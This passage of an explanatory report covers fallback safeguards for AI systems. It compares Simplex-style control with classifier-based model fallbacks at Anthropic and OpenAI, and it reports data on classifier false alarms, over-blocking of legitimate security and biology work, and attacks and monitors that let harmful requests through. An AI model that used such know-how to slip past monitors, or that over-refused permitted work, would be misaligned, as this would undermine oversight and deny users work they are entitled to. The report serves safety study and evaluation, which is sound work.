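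Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. It then recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles and began resuming freeway trips on June 25 with an update. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that it *might* be in one. The car can therefore slow down without confidently classifying the area as a construction zone, but only if it detects some sign of one.

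The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

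California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on November 11. The department said the latest incidents happened after earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix. Waymo also suspended freeway driving outside California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in five areas. City driving continued. By November 30, Waymo had recalled the software on 4,488 vehicles, but its only remedy so far was to keep them off freeways.

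The ban is a crude but dependable fallback. A car can use a map to check whether a road is a freeway, which is more reliable than trying to recognise a closed lane. But Waymo loses every freeway trip, including those that would not have encountered a closure.

### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which Sha set out in the article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), handles unfamiliar conditions without having to identify them. It combines a complex, untrusted controller with a simple, trusted one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose new flight controller has a backup based on the well-tested control laws of the older 747. The method works as follows:

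1. Engineers verify the trusted controller and calculate its recoverable region, the set of states from which it can keep the system safe. For example, they can choose a Lyapunov function V and a level c such that no forbidden state has V ≤ c. V falls while the trusted controller is in charge, so a state that starts at or below c stays there.
2. The untrusted controller runs the system while the state is inside this region.
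3. At every control cycle, a switch calculates how far the state could move before the trusted controller could take effect. If the state might leave the region in that time, the switch fires immediately.
4. The trusted controller brings the system back towards the middle of the region. The untrusted controller may return only once the state is well inside, which provides hysteresis.

The safety proof covers any command that the untrusted controller can physically carry out, so nobody has to verify that controller. Whatever is causing the system to approach danger, the switch only has to check the handover condition, which here is that the state is still in the recoverable region.

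Run-time assurance is the broader name for methods that check a controller during operation and override it when necessary. Some replace the controller, as Simplex does, while others change an unsafe command just enough to make it safe.

A car approaching a stationary obstacle shows how early the switch has to fire. Suppose the car travels at v = 20 metres per second, the brakes take effect τ = 0.5 seconds after the switch fires, and the car then slows at a = 5 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

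vτ + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

The switch must therefore happen before the gap falls to 50 metres. If the system checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel 2 metres between checks, so the threshold has to be at least 52 metres. The calculation also assumes a constant speed during the delay. If the untrusted controller could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared until the brakes took effect, the car would need about 57 metres to stop.

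The required distance also depends on the road. If a wet surface halves the car's deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 90 metres to stop. A switch that still fires at 50 metres leaves 40 metres for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. So the trusted controller has an operating regime too. Engineers can design it for the worst surface they expect, but it will then intervene unnecessarily many times on dry roads. Or they can use a detector to set the threshold, in which case safety again depends on the detector.

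Sometimes the switch can't happen early enough. If an obstacle first comes into view 30 metres ahead, around a bend, a car at 20 metres per second is already outside the recoverable region. To stop within 30 metres on a dry road, it can be going no faster than 15 metres per second. The safety mechanism therefore has to limit the car's speed before the bend, while no danger is visible.

### When the fallback is not safe

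Simplex assumes that the trusted controller can keep the system safe from wherever it takes over. A car can often stop, but even a cautious response can be dangerous, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. A fallback can also be too weak. In May 2026, Waymo recalled software that, after detecting a flooded lane on a higher-speed road, might slow the car but still drive it into the water, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

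An aircraft can't stop in the air, so it needs a fallback that keeps it flying. On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) summarises the findings of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the readings temporarily disagreed. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to "alternate law", a different set of rules for turning the pilots' stick movements into movements of the control surfaces.

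The aircraft responded to the bad data as its designers intended. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system rejected the data and changed to a control law with fewer protections against leaving the safe range of flight. This resembles a "none of these" outcome, in which the automation stops using an unreliable measurement and hands control to people.

The two copilots then had to fly the aircraft by hand with unreliable airspeed readings while the captain was out of the cockpit. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, they had no training in hand flying at high altitude or with questionable airspeed readings. Neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, their control inputs took the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. A stall warning,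 which signals that the wing is losing lift, sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilots did not regain control, and all 228 people on board died.

The fault that made the fallback necessary also made it harder to carry out, because it removed the autopilot, some of the protections and reliable airspeed readings at the same time. The aircraft was still flying at the handover, so its physical state alone did not make the crash inevitable. But a safe handover also depended on the crew recognising the problem and knowing what to do. These were preconditions for the human controller, and the switch did not check them.

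People can be a good fallback if they have enough time, information and practice. Engineers who rely on them need to test the handover with realistic crews and faults, as they would test a backup controller. An AI service that falls back on a person or a weaker model needs to have its handover tested in the same way.

### A language model supervising a chemical plant

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tests both a choice between controllers and a safety check with a fallback. The plant is a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The top product should contain 99% of the lighter component and the bottom product only 1%.

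A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposed new purity targets every five minutes. A linear controller, not the language model, moved the valves to pursue those targets, planning its moves with a linearized model of the column. Rosenthal compared this arrangement with the linear controller alone at 16 unusual combinations of feed rate and composition. The table gives the 95th percentile of the accumulated purity error, so lower is better.

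| Task | With the language model | Linear controller alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the specified purities from a distant starting point | 58.6 | 162.1 |
| Hold the specified purities when the feed changes | 3.90 | 0.38 |

Adding the language model helped when the column was far from its target, where the linear approximation is least accurate, but it made the error about ten times as large when the column was already at its target.

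The language model's advantage on the first task needs more testing. The comparison included no gain-scheduled or nonlinear controller, and either might do as well as the language model when the linear approximation is poor. In a repeat with another model, Nemotron-3-Super, only 33 of 800 runs of the first task finished, too few to confirm the advantage. The disadvantage on the second task recurred, although the model's error was only about 1.7 to 2 times that of the linear controller.

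Much of the trouble on the second task came from the language model misinterpreting its target. At one operating point, after the feed rate rose by 20%, the model treated the disturbed purity as its new target in six of ten runs and let the target drift further from the specification. Rosenthal then added one clarifying instruction to the prompt, and none of the ten new runs showed the drift.

Rosenthal also tested a gate on the language model's proposals. The gate copied the state of the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead under the proposed targets, and checked it against nine limits on purities, flows and liquid levels. If the copy broke a limit, the gate blocked the proposal and kept the last targets it had accepted. The linear controller stayed in place throughout, whereas Simplex hands control to a separate trusted controller.

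The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals:

- In 318 cases, it replaced a proposal that departed from the specification with the specification itself.
- In 221 cases, it blocked the specification and replaced it with the same specification, so the block had no effect.
- In 51 cases, it blocked the first proposal of a run. There was no earlier target to fall back on, and the run ended.

Most of the blocks came from a flaw in the design of the limits. The target top purity was 0.99, which was also the maximum the gate allowed. The linear controller often settled less than 0.001 above this value, which was enough to trigger the gate. At one operating point, where the language model had behaved well without the gate, the gate rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs. Rosenthal suggests setting the target slightly below the limit, but did not test this.

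The gate reduced the harm from drifting targets but did not prevent the drift. The 95th percentile error at the worst operating point fell from 11.5 to 0.77, but none of the runs that Rosenthal checked returned to within 0.001 of the specified purities within the hour. The gate accepted each early change because it looked safe over the next 30 minutes. By the time the gate blocked a proposal, the last accepted target had already drifted from the specification, which shows that a fallback based on the untrusted controller's earlier choices can carry over that controller's mistakes.

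Rosenthal proposes using the linear controller by default and bringing in the language model only when a detector finds that the linear approximation no longer fits or that the column must reach a distant target. The gate would check every proposal. Rosenthal did not build or test this system. It would need a reliable detector and a rule for returning control to the linear controller, including a step that restores the original specification if the language model has moved the target.

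## Which AI systems already switch safeguards by detected regime?

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run services that switch safeguards based on a detector's output. The detector labels a request, a conversation or an account, and the label determines which model answers or which rules apply. The regimes are kinds of use or user, and the fallback is often a less capable model.

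### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also supplies the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted organisations under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had concluded that models of this class were good enough at hacking and research biology to help people cause serious harm. Waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It instead released the model with restrictions on the topics that worried it most.

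The restrictions rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model writes. At launch, Anthropic used them to screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic considered this much better for users than a refusal.

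The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A web page can therefore trigger a fallback even if the user typed nothing about hacking or biology. A later model, Opus 5, has a two-stage cybersecurity detector, according to the article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A probe reads the network's internal activity on every request, and a second model evaluates the input and output of the requests that the probe flags.

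Anthropic has since changed some of the routes. With Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, most applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the same two routes for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 also falls back to Opus 5 for a few tasks in developing the most advanced language models. If a classifier detects an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning, it blocks the request outright.

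The boundary between regimes therefore depends on the model as well as the request. A virology question that makes Opus 5.5 fall back to Opus 5 causes no fallback if the user asks Opus 5 directly. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable of the long research tasks that could make such questions dangerous.

After an automatic switch, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back by hand. If the user does switch back, the classifiers check the conversation again, and the original request may trigger another fallback if it is still there. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or send it to a weaker model. Developers using Anthropic's programming interface (API) have to set up a fallback, and until they do, a flagged request stops.

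Unlike Simplex, Anthropic's rule sets no safety condition for returning to the stronger model. The user decides when to switch back, and the classifiers that caused the original switch are the main check on that decision.

### The safety margin

A classifier that blocked only clearly harmful requests would let some harmful ones through, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to also block some requests that are probably harmless. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

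As with the Cruise car's decision to move after a collision, the right threshold depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability p that a request is harmful, and suppose that answering a harmful request is R times as bad as sending a harmless one to a weaker model. Blocking is the better choice whenever

pR > 1 − p, or p > 1/(R + 1).

If R is 999, the threshold is 0.1%. The classifier should then block a request that is 99% likely to be harmless, because a 1% chance of harm is ten times the threshold.

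For cybersecurity, Anthropic divided requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
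| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with occasional false alarms |

"Dual use" means that the same work can help either an attacker or a defender. Anthropic acknowledges that, for the high-risk group, the difference between attack and defense lies in who is doing the work and under what authority. Requests often don't include that information. Biology has the same problem. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with such work could look much the same from a drug company as from a poisoner.

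Even a better classifier cannot distinguish two people who send identical text, so Anthropic also uses identity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the less restricted Mythos model. In control terms, verifying identity adds a second scheduling variable that cannot be inferred from the text. Verification takes time and excludes legitimate users who cannot or do not want to prove who they are.

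### How often the fallbacks happen

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performed effectively the same as Mythos 5. The 95% figure came from early data, and Anthropic has changed the classifiers several times since.

It is also an average over very different users. At launch the classifiers blocked almost all biology queries. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions, every one of their sessions could have fallen back without bringing the overall share of sessions with no fallback below 95%. Security workers had similar trouble. SecurityBrief quotes a practitioner who found that ordinary terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw, frequently triggered the fallback. Anthropic's figure of roughly 5% counts all sessions with a fallback, whether the flag was right or wrong,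 so the practitioner was mistaken to treat it as a false-positive rate.

The classifiers then became stricter in one area and looser in others. A new cybersecurity classifier in July 2026 flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In August, Anthropic announced an update that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. To make the update, the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, asked experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

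Anthropic has described the 85% in two ways. The August announcement applies it to all biology-related fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version, applies it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which leaves out professional research. Under either description, a patient who asks about a blood test should notice a large improvement, but a virologist may notice none. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the update still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic also did not consider Fable 5 usable for professional drug development.

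Fable 5.1 brought a further reduction. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this came from a rule change, since Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but still not to develop exploits for them. The 60% therefore reflects both a more precise detector and a smaller restricted regime. Fallbacks could fall because of either change, or because the detector missed more harmful requests, so the drop alone cannot show the cause.

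Anthropic's billing rules suggest that harmless cybersecurity work still sets off more false alarms than harmless biology work. Anthropic charges for a request that a biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything, partly because false alarms are rarest for biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models. It does not charge for a cybersecurity request blocked at that stage. The next section covers the problem of measuring false-alarm rates.

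### The safeguard that users could not see

One of Fable 5's original safeguards reduced the model's ability without notifying the user. Fable 5 still answered, but less capably, when the system detected certain requests about developing advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, a document on its capabilities and risks. According to the methods quoted in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, push the network's internal activity in a chosen direction, or use a version with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

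The company used the safeguard to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled that his access could be cut in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and argued that it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was restricting for others.

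Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible within 48 hours. A detector is harder to work around when users don't know it has flagged their request, but secrecy also hides its mistakes from the people best placed to report them. The safeguard affected only a tiny share of traffic, but the affected users had no way to tell. A researcher with a harmless project might have blamed a bad result on the idea being tested, and anyone who measured Fable 5's ability on such tasks could have unknowingly measured the weakened version.

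### OpenAI's cybersecurity checks

OpenAI had introduced its own rerouting four months earlier, with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. A model qualifies if, for example, it can automate a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but the model had crossed the warning thresholds on all three of the company's tests, so OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It set this default because of doubt about the model, before any user had sent a request.

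*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that when classifiers detected suspicious activity, the service sent the whole request to GPT-5.2, a model less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that "Find vulnerabilities in my code" might come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or from someone who wants to attack it. Because the wording of a request isn't enough to tell them apart, OpenAI set up a programme that gives trusted users greater access. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also held back full API access, which would have let people automate their use of the model at scale.

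OpenAI warned that the safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted the classifiers, and some users soon complained. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, one user objected to "false triggers about cybersecurity" that locked people out of the better model until they verified their identity. The same user quoted a message about OpenAI's plan to add notices of rerouting in all versions of Codex, so some flagged users had probably been getting answers from the weaker model without a clear notice. Vaughan's account indicates that the system had a notice by April. One forum thread is not enough to estimate how many people the classifiers flagged wrongly.

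OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.6, from June 2026, replace automatic rerouting with a delay. OpenAI pauses the response while an automated system checks it, then either continues or tells the user it cannot show the content. The user may retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster, less capable model that skips this extra check. OpenAI promises Codex will not use this control to switch models silently. The pause is a useful alternative to an immediate fallback because a wrongly flagged user can still get the more capable model's answer by waiting.

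The detector also uses an account's recent history. If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, OpenAI may check every request from it for a time, even one about cooking. New risky activity extends the period. Supervisors that compare models of an aircraft similarly give less weight to older errors. Using past activity helps catch someone who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests, but it can also put a security researcher under extra checks unrelated to the current request.

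OpenAI's API has harsher rules. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models rated High or above for cybersecurity, including the specialist models GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend access to the model without automatically switching to a weaker one. A business that hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier may lose access for all of them. It can appeal if it needs access back before a seven-day period ends.

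OpenAI also advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to review each proposed action, pause ambiguous ones for a person's approval, and refuse to proceed if no review is available, which engineers call "failing closed". This last rule is one of the few explicit instructions from either company for what to do when the detector stops working, though developers have to implement the rule themselves.

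### What falling back to a weaker model achieves

Anthropic sends flagged biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5 because Opus 5 is less capable in biology and so can't help a malicious user as much. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) likewise describes the original fallback as a move to lower-performing models.

This does not show that the weaker model behaves well. Anthropic's automated tests found that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse, similar to Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so by that measure, a fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 reduced capability and left behaviour about the same.

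The protection therefore covers only harms that require skills the weaker model lacks. A less capable model may be unable to write a new exploit for a well-defended server, but it can still delete a customer's files by mistake. It might be more likely to do so if it understands the task less well. Nobody has a safety proof for Opus 4.8 like the one Simplex requires for its trusted controller.

The fallback model also has to stay below the dangerous level of capability. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was better at cybersecurity than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 itself falls back to Opus 4.8. A company that wants to retire a fallback model needs evidence, for each topic separately, that the replacement is also below the dangerous level, because a model may be weak enough on one topic and too strong on another.

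### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced on September 2 that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with people in distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, regardless of which model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before they answer. OpenAI expected them to behave better in these conversations because its tests had found that they follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. Unlike the cybersecurity fallbacks, this one needs evidence about how the fallback model behaves. Following guidelines more consistently helps a distressed person only if the guidelines suit the situation.

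The detector is a router that uses the context of the conversation. OpenAI's plan gave signs of acute distress as an example of a trigger. By September 28, when OpenAI had started testing the system, it described the triggers more broadly. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that the system might switch models when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Turley was responding to what he called strong reactions from users of GPT-4o, an older model. ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked, but a user who didn't ask could pick one model and get replies from another without knowing it.

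Turley also explained that the router makes a new decision for each message and that any switch is temporary, whereas under Anthropic's rule the fallback model stays on. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of messages at random in a 30-message conversation, a new decision each time would result in an average of 0.6 replies from the fallback model. If the fallback stayed on and the user never switched back, the average would be 7.7, because an early false alarm would affect every later reply.

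A false alarm therefore does much less harm when the router decides message by message. But the service can then change models repeatedly within one conversation, and the protection ends as soon as the detector misses a message. Someone who has just described a crisis may follow it with "thanks, I'm fine now", which the detector may not flag. A router with hysteresis would need stronger evidence to leave the sensitive regime than to enter it. Changing models partway through a conversation also has other effects, which matter more during long tasks.

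### Age prediction

OpenAI also uses a detector to decide whether an account should have ChatGPT's protections for teenagers. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed. The teen version may use the same model under different rules. It reduces some content, including graphic violence, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting, and it can limit some features.

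OpenAI applies the teen version if its system predicts that an eligible account *may* belong to someone under 18, even if the owner gave an adult's date of birth. It errs towards the teen version because a 14-year-old misclassified as an adult may see material that OpenAI considers unsuitable for children, while an adult misclassified as a teen loses some content and features until they correct the mistake.

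OpenAI's prediction of a user's age can change at any time, although age itself seems an ideal scheduling variable because it changes slowly and in only one direction. An account that OpenAI has treated as an adult's may later move into the teen version. Nobody becomes younger, so unless the account has a new user, the detector was wrong either before the move or after it. Engineers could therefore require more evidence for such a move, but a teenager first mistaken for an adult would then go without protection for longer.

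Adults who end up in the teen version can verify their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries, both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI does not receive them. After verification, OpenAI stops predicting the person's age, which prevents further switching. But the adult has to give a third party sensitive information to correct an error they did not make. The GPT-5.3-Codex users who objected to identity checks faced the same trade-off.

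### The systems compared

The table lists the most recent rules described above for each system. The two companies have changed these rules often. The entry on routing sensitive conversations is based on OpenAI's description from September 2025.

| System | Regimes | Detector | What changes | When in doubt | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Ordinary use, offensive cybersecurity, dual-use biology | Classifiers that check everything the model reads | Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 answers | A safety margin blocks some probably harmless requests | User reselects the model, and the classifiers check again |
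| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Ordinary coding, suspicious cyber activity | Classifiers | GPT-5.2 answers | Strict safeguards although the model's capability was uncertain | Identity check |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Ordinary use, risky cyber or biology activity | Automated checks of content and recent account activity | An extra check delays or blocks the answer | Check before answering | Account checks end after a period without new risky activity |
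| OpenAI API models rated High or Critical | Ordinary use, suspicious cyber activity | Activity thresholds | Access stops temporarily | Suspend access during review | End of the suspension, or an appeal |
| ChatGPT, sensitive conversations | Ordinary and sensitive topics | Router that decides for each message | A reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 answers | May switch if a conversation only touches on a sensitive topic | Automatic, at a later message |
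| ChatGPT, age prediction | Adult, under 18 | Prediction from topics and account use | Teen protections apply | Teen version if the user "may" be under 18 | Selfie or identity document, or a new prediction |

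## How reliably can an AI system's regime be detected?

The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI switch are only as reliable as the labels that trigger them. An airspeed reading that is off by 2 metres per second is still close to the true speed, and a wider gap between two thresholds can compensate for the error. But a label such as "malicious" is either right or wrong, and for many requests nobody finds out whether the label was correct.

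### What the text leaves out

Engineers can check an airspeed sensor in a wind tunnel, where they know the true speed. They have no such reference for a user's intent or authorisation, and a request may reveal neither, as with the snake-venom research. Applying even a clear written rule can require knowing them. For example, Anthropic classes reverse engineering malware as benign and debugging it as prohibited, but a defender studying a sample and a criminal repairing one could paste in the same code and ask why the same function fails.

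When an agent's regime is unclear, the missing fact is often about an organisation. Deleting old customer records is routine if company policy requires it and a disaster if the user has misread the policy, but the user's command looks the same in both cases.

The right label can also change while the text stays the same. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. An AI model that could find it then would have given an attacker a new capability, but today it would add nothing because scanners already detect the flaw. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for advanced models whose abilities depend on their prompts, tools and surrounding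 systems.

### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are high-risk. Its classifier catches 99% of the high-risk requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | High-risk | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are right, or about 1 in 100. In general, if π is the share of requests that are high-risk, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

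share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, the false-positive rate f matters far more than the detection rate d. Raising d from 99% to 100% adds one correct flag, while cutting f from 1% to 0.1% removes about 9,000 wrong ones.

The same classifier's flags are correct 99% of the time on a test set where half the requests are harmful, but only 50% of the time on a service where 1% are harmful. A developer therefore cannot use the test-set figure to estimate how often flags will be correct on a live service without knowing how common harmful requests are on each.

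Most classifiers produce a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which a request counts as high-risk. The next table shows the effect of moving this threshold. It assumes that the scores of harmless and high-risk requests follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold reproduces the error rates above.

| False-positive rate | High-risk requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
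|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 1,000 | 8.6% |
| 0.01% | 18 | 100 | 45% |

As before, let R be how many times worse it is to miss a high-risk request than to block a harmless one. The total harm is the number of requests wrongly flagged plus R times the number missed. Of the four false-positive rates, 0.1% does the least harm when R is 100, 1% when R is 10,000, and 5% when R is 100,000. A company that fears a biological weapon may reasonably accept a classifier whose flags are almost all wrong. Anthropic's safety margin is based on this reasoning.

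### Error rates in practice

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system ran on the company's live traffic in "shadow" mode, labelling conversations without blocking any. It flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version.

Even at this very low rate, most flags can be false if high-risk requests are rare. A flag rate of 0.05% produces 500 flags per 1,000,000 requests. If 100 of the requests were high-risk and the classifier caught all of them, the other 400 flags would be false. Under the same assumptions, the earlier version would produce 3,800 flags, of which 3,700 would be false.

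The system works in two stages to reduce compute. In one version, a lightweight classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a more accurate classifier. If the first classifier passes on nearly all the high-risk requests, they are about ten times as common in the traffic the second receives as in the full traffic. A second stage also removes false alarms, provided the two classifiers don't make the same mistakes.

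False negatives are harder to measure. A company can have people read the requests it flags, but the ones it misses are among hundreds of thousands that nobody reads. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, had this problem with a monitor that looks for cheating by AI models. It estimated the monitor's miss rate from examples people had found by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because there may be cases that nobody has found.

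Cunningham and colleagues instead measured how hard it was to get past the classifiers. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found a single technique that made the model answer all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is good evidence of how much effort an attack takes, but it does not measure the share of harmful requests that get through. A two-stage version without the final improvements also withstood testers in the company's bounty programme, but experts outside the programme broke it with substantial effort and automated tools.

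*Conf-Guard* (2026) reports both kinds of error on the same data. Its test used attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. The table shows the share of these attacks that got past Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, and past two versions of Conf-Guard, a detection method built on Llama Guard's scores.

| Harmless requests refused | Llama Guard 3 | Conf-Guard, prompts only | Conf-Guard, prompts and replies |
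|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.9% | 88.8% | 84.3% |
| 5% | 79.8% | 75.3% | 62.9% |
| 10% | 74.2% | 67.4% | 61.8% |
| 15% | 65.2% | 62.9% | 57.3% |

Even a service that refused 15% of harmless requests would have let through more than half of these attacks. Most margins of error are between 7 and 10 percentage points, so most of the differences between the prompts-only version and Llama Guard alone are too small to be sure of. The figures cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's because the attacks, the topics and the definition of success all differ.

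A monitor's miss rate also depends on how well testers prepare their attacks. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, describes a UK AISI study in which the same monitor missed at most 0.5% of an agent's harmful actions in standard tests, but up to 23% when the researchers prepared the attacks better.

### Changes in topic, language and length

An error rate measured on one mix of requests may not hold on another. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds could flag far more of a toxicology laboratory's requests, which look very different from those conversations.

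Language can have the same effect. Suppose 97% of a service's traffic is in English, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 3% is in a language with a rate of 2%. The overall rate is 0.16%, which looks low, but the rate for speakers of the second language is 20 times the rate for English speakers. As with the taxiing aircraft in bright and dark conditions, the pooled figure describes neither group well. Pooling could hide a high miss rate in the second language just as easily.

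Longer tasks give a detector more chances to be wrong. If a classifier judges each passage separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, a harmless task of 500 passages has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem in their linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the network's internal activity at each token (a word or part of a word) and converts it into a probability of harm. During training, they average the scores over a window of consecutive tokens so that one unusually high score doesn't flag a whole conversation, much as requiring three bad gyroscope readings in a row prevents a false alarm from a single bad one.

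Long conversations can also hide harm, because a message may be dangerous only in light of earlier ones. Llama Guard classified the attacks in the table without the conversation's history, which may partly explain its poor results. Anthropic's earlier system classified the model's replies without the user's prompts. When Cunningham and colleagues used one classifier to evaluate prompts and replies together, testers found serious attacks about half as often per attempt. However, that comparison is based on 13 attacks against the old system and 2 against the new one.

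### When the user or the model can influence the detector

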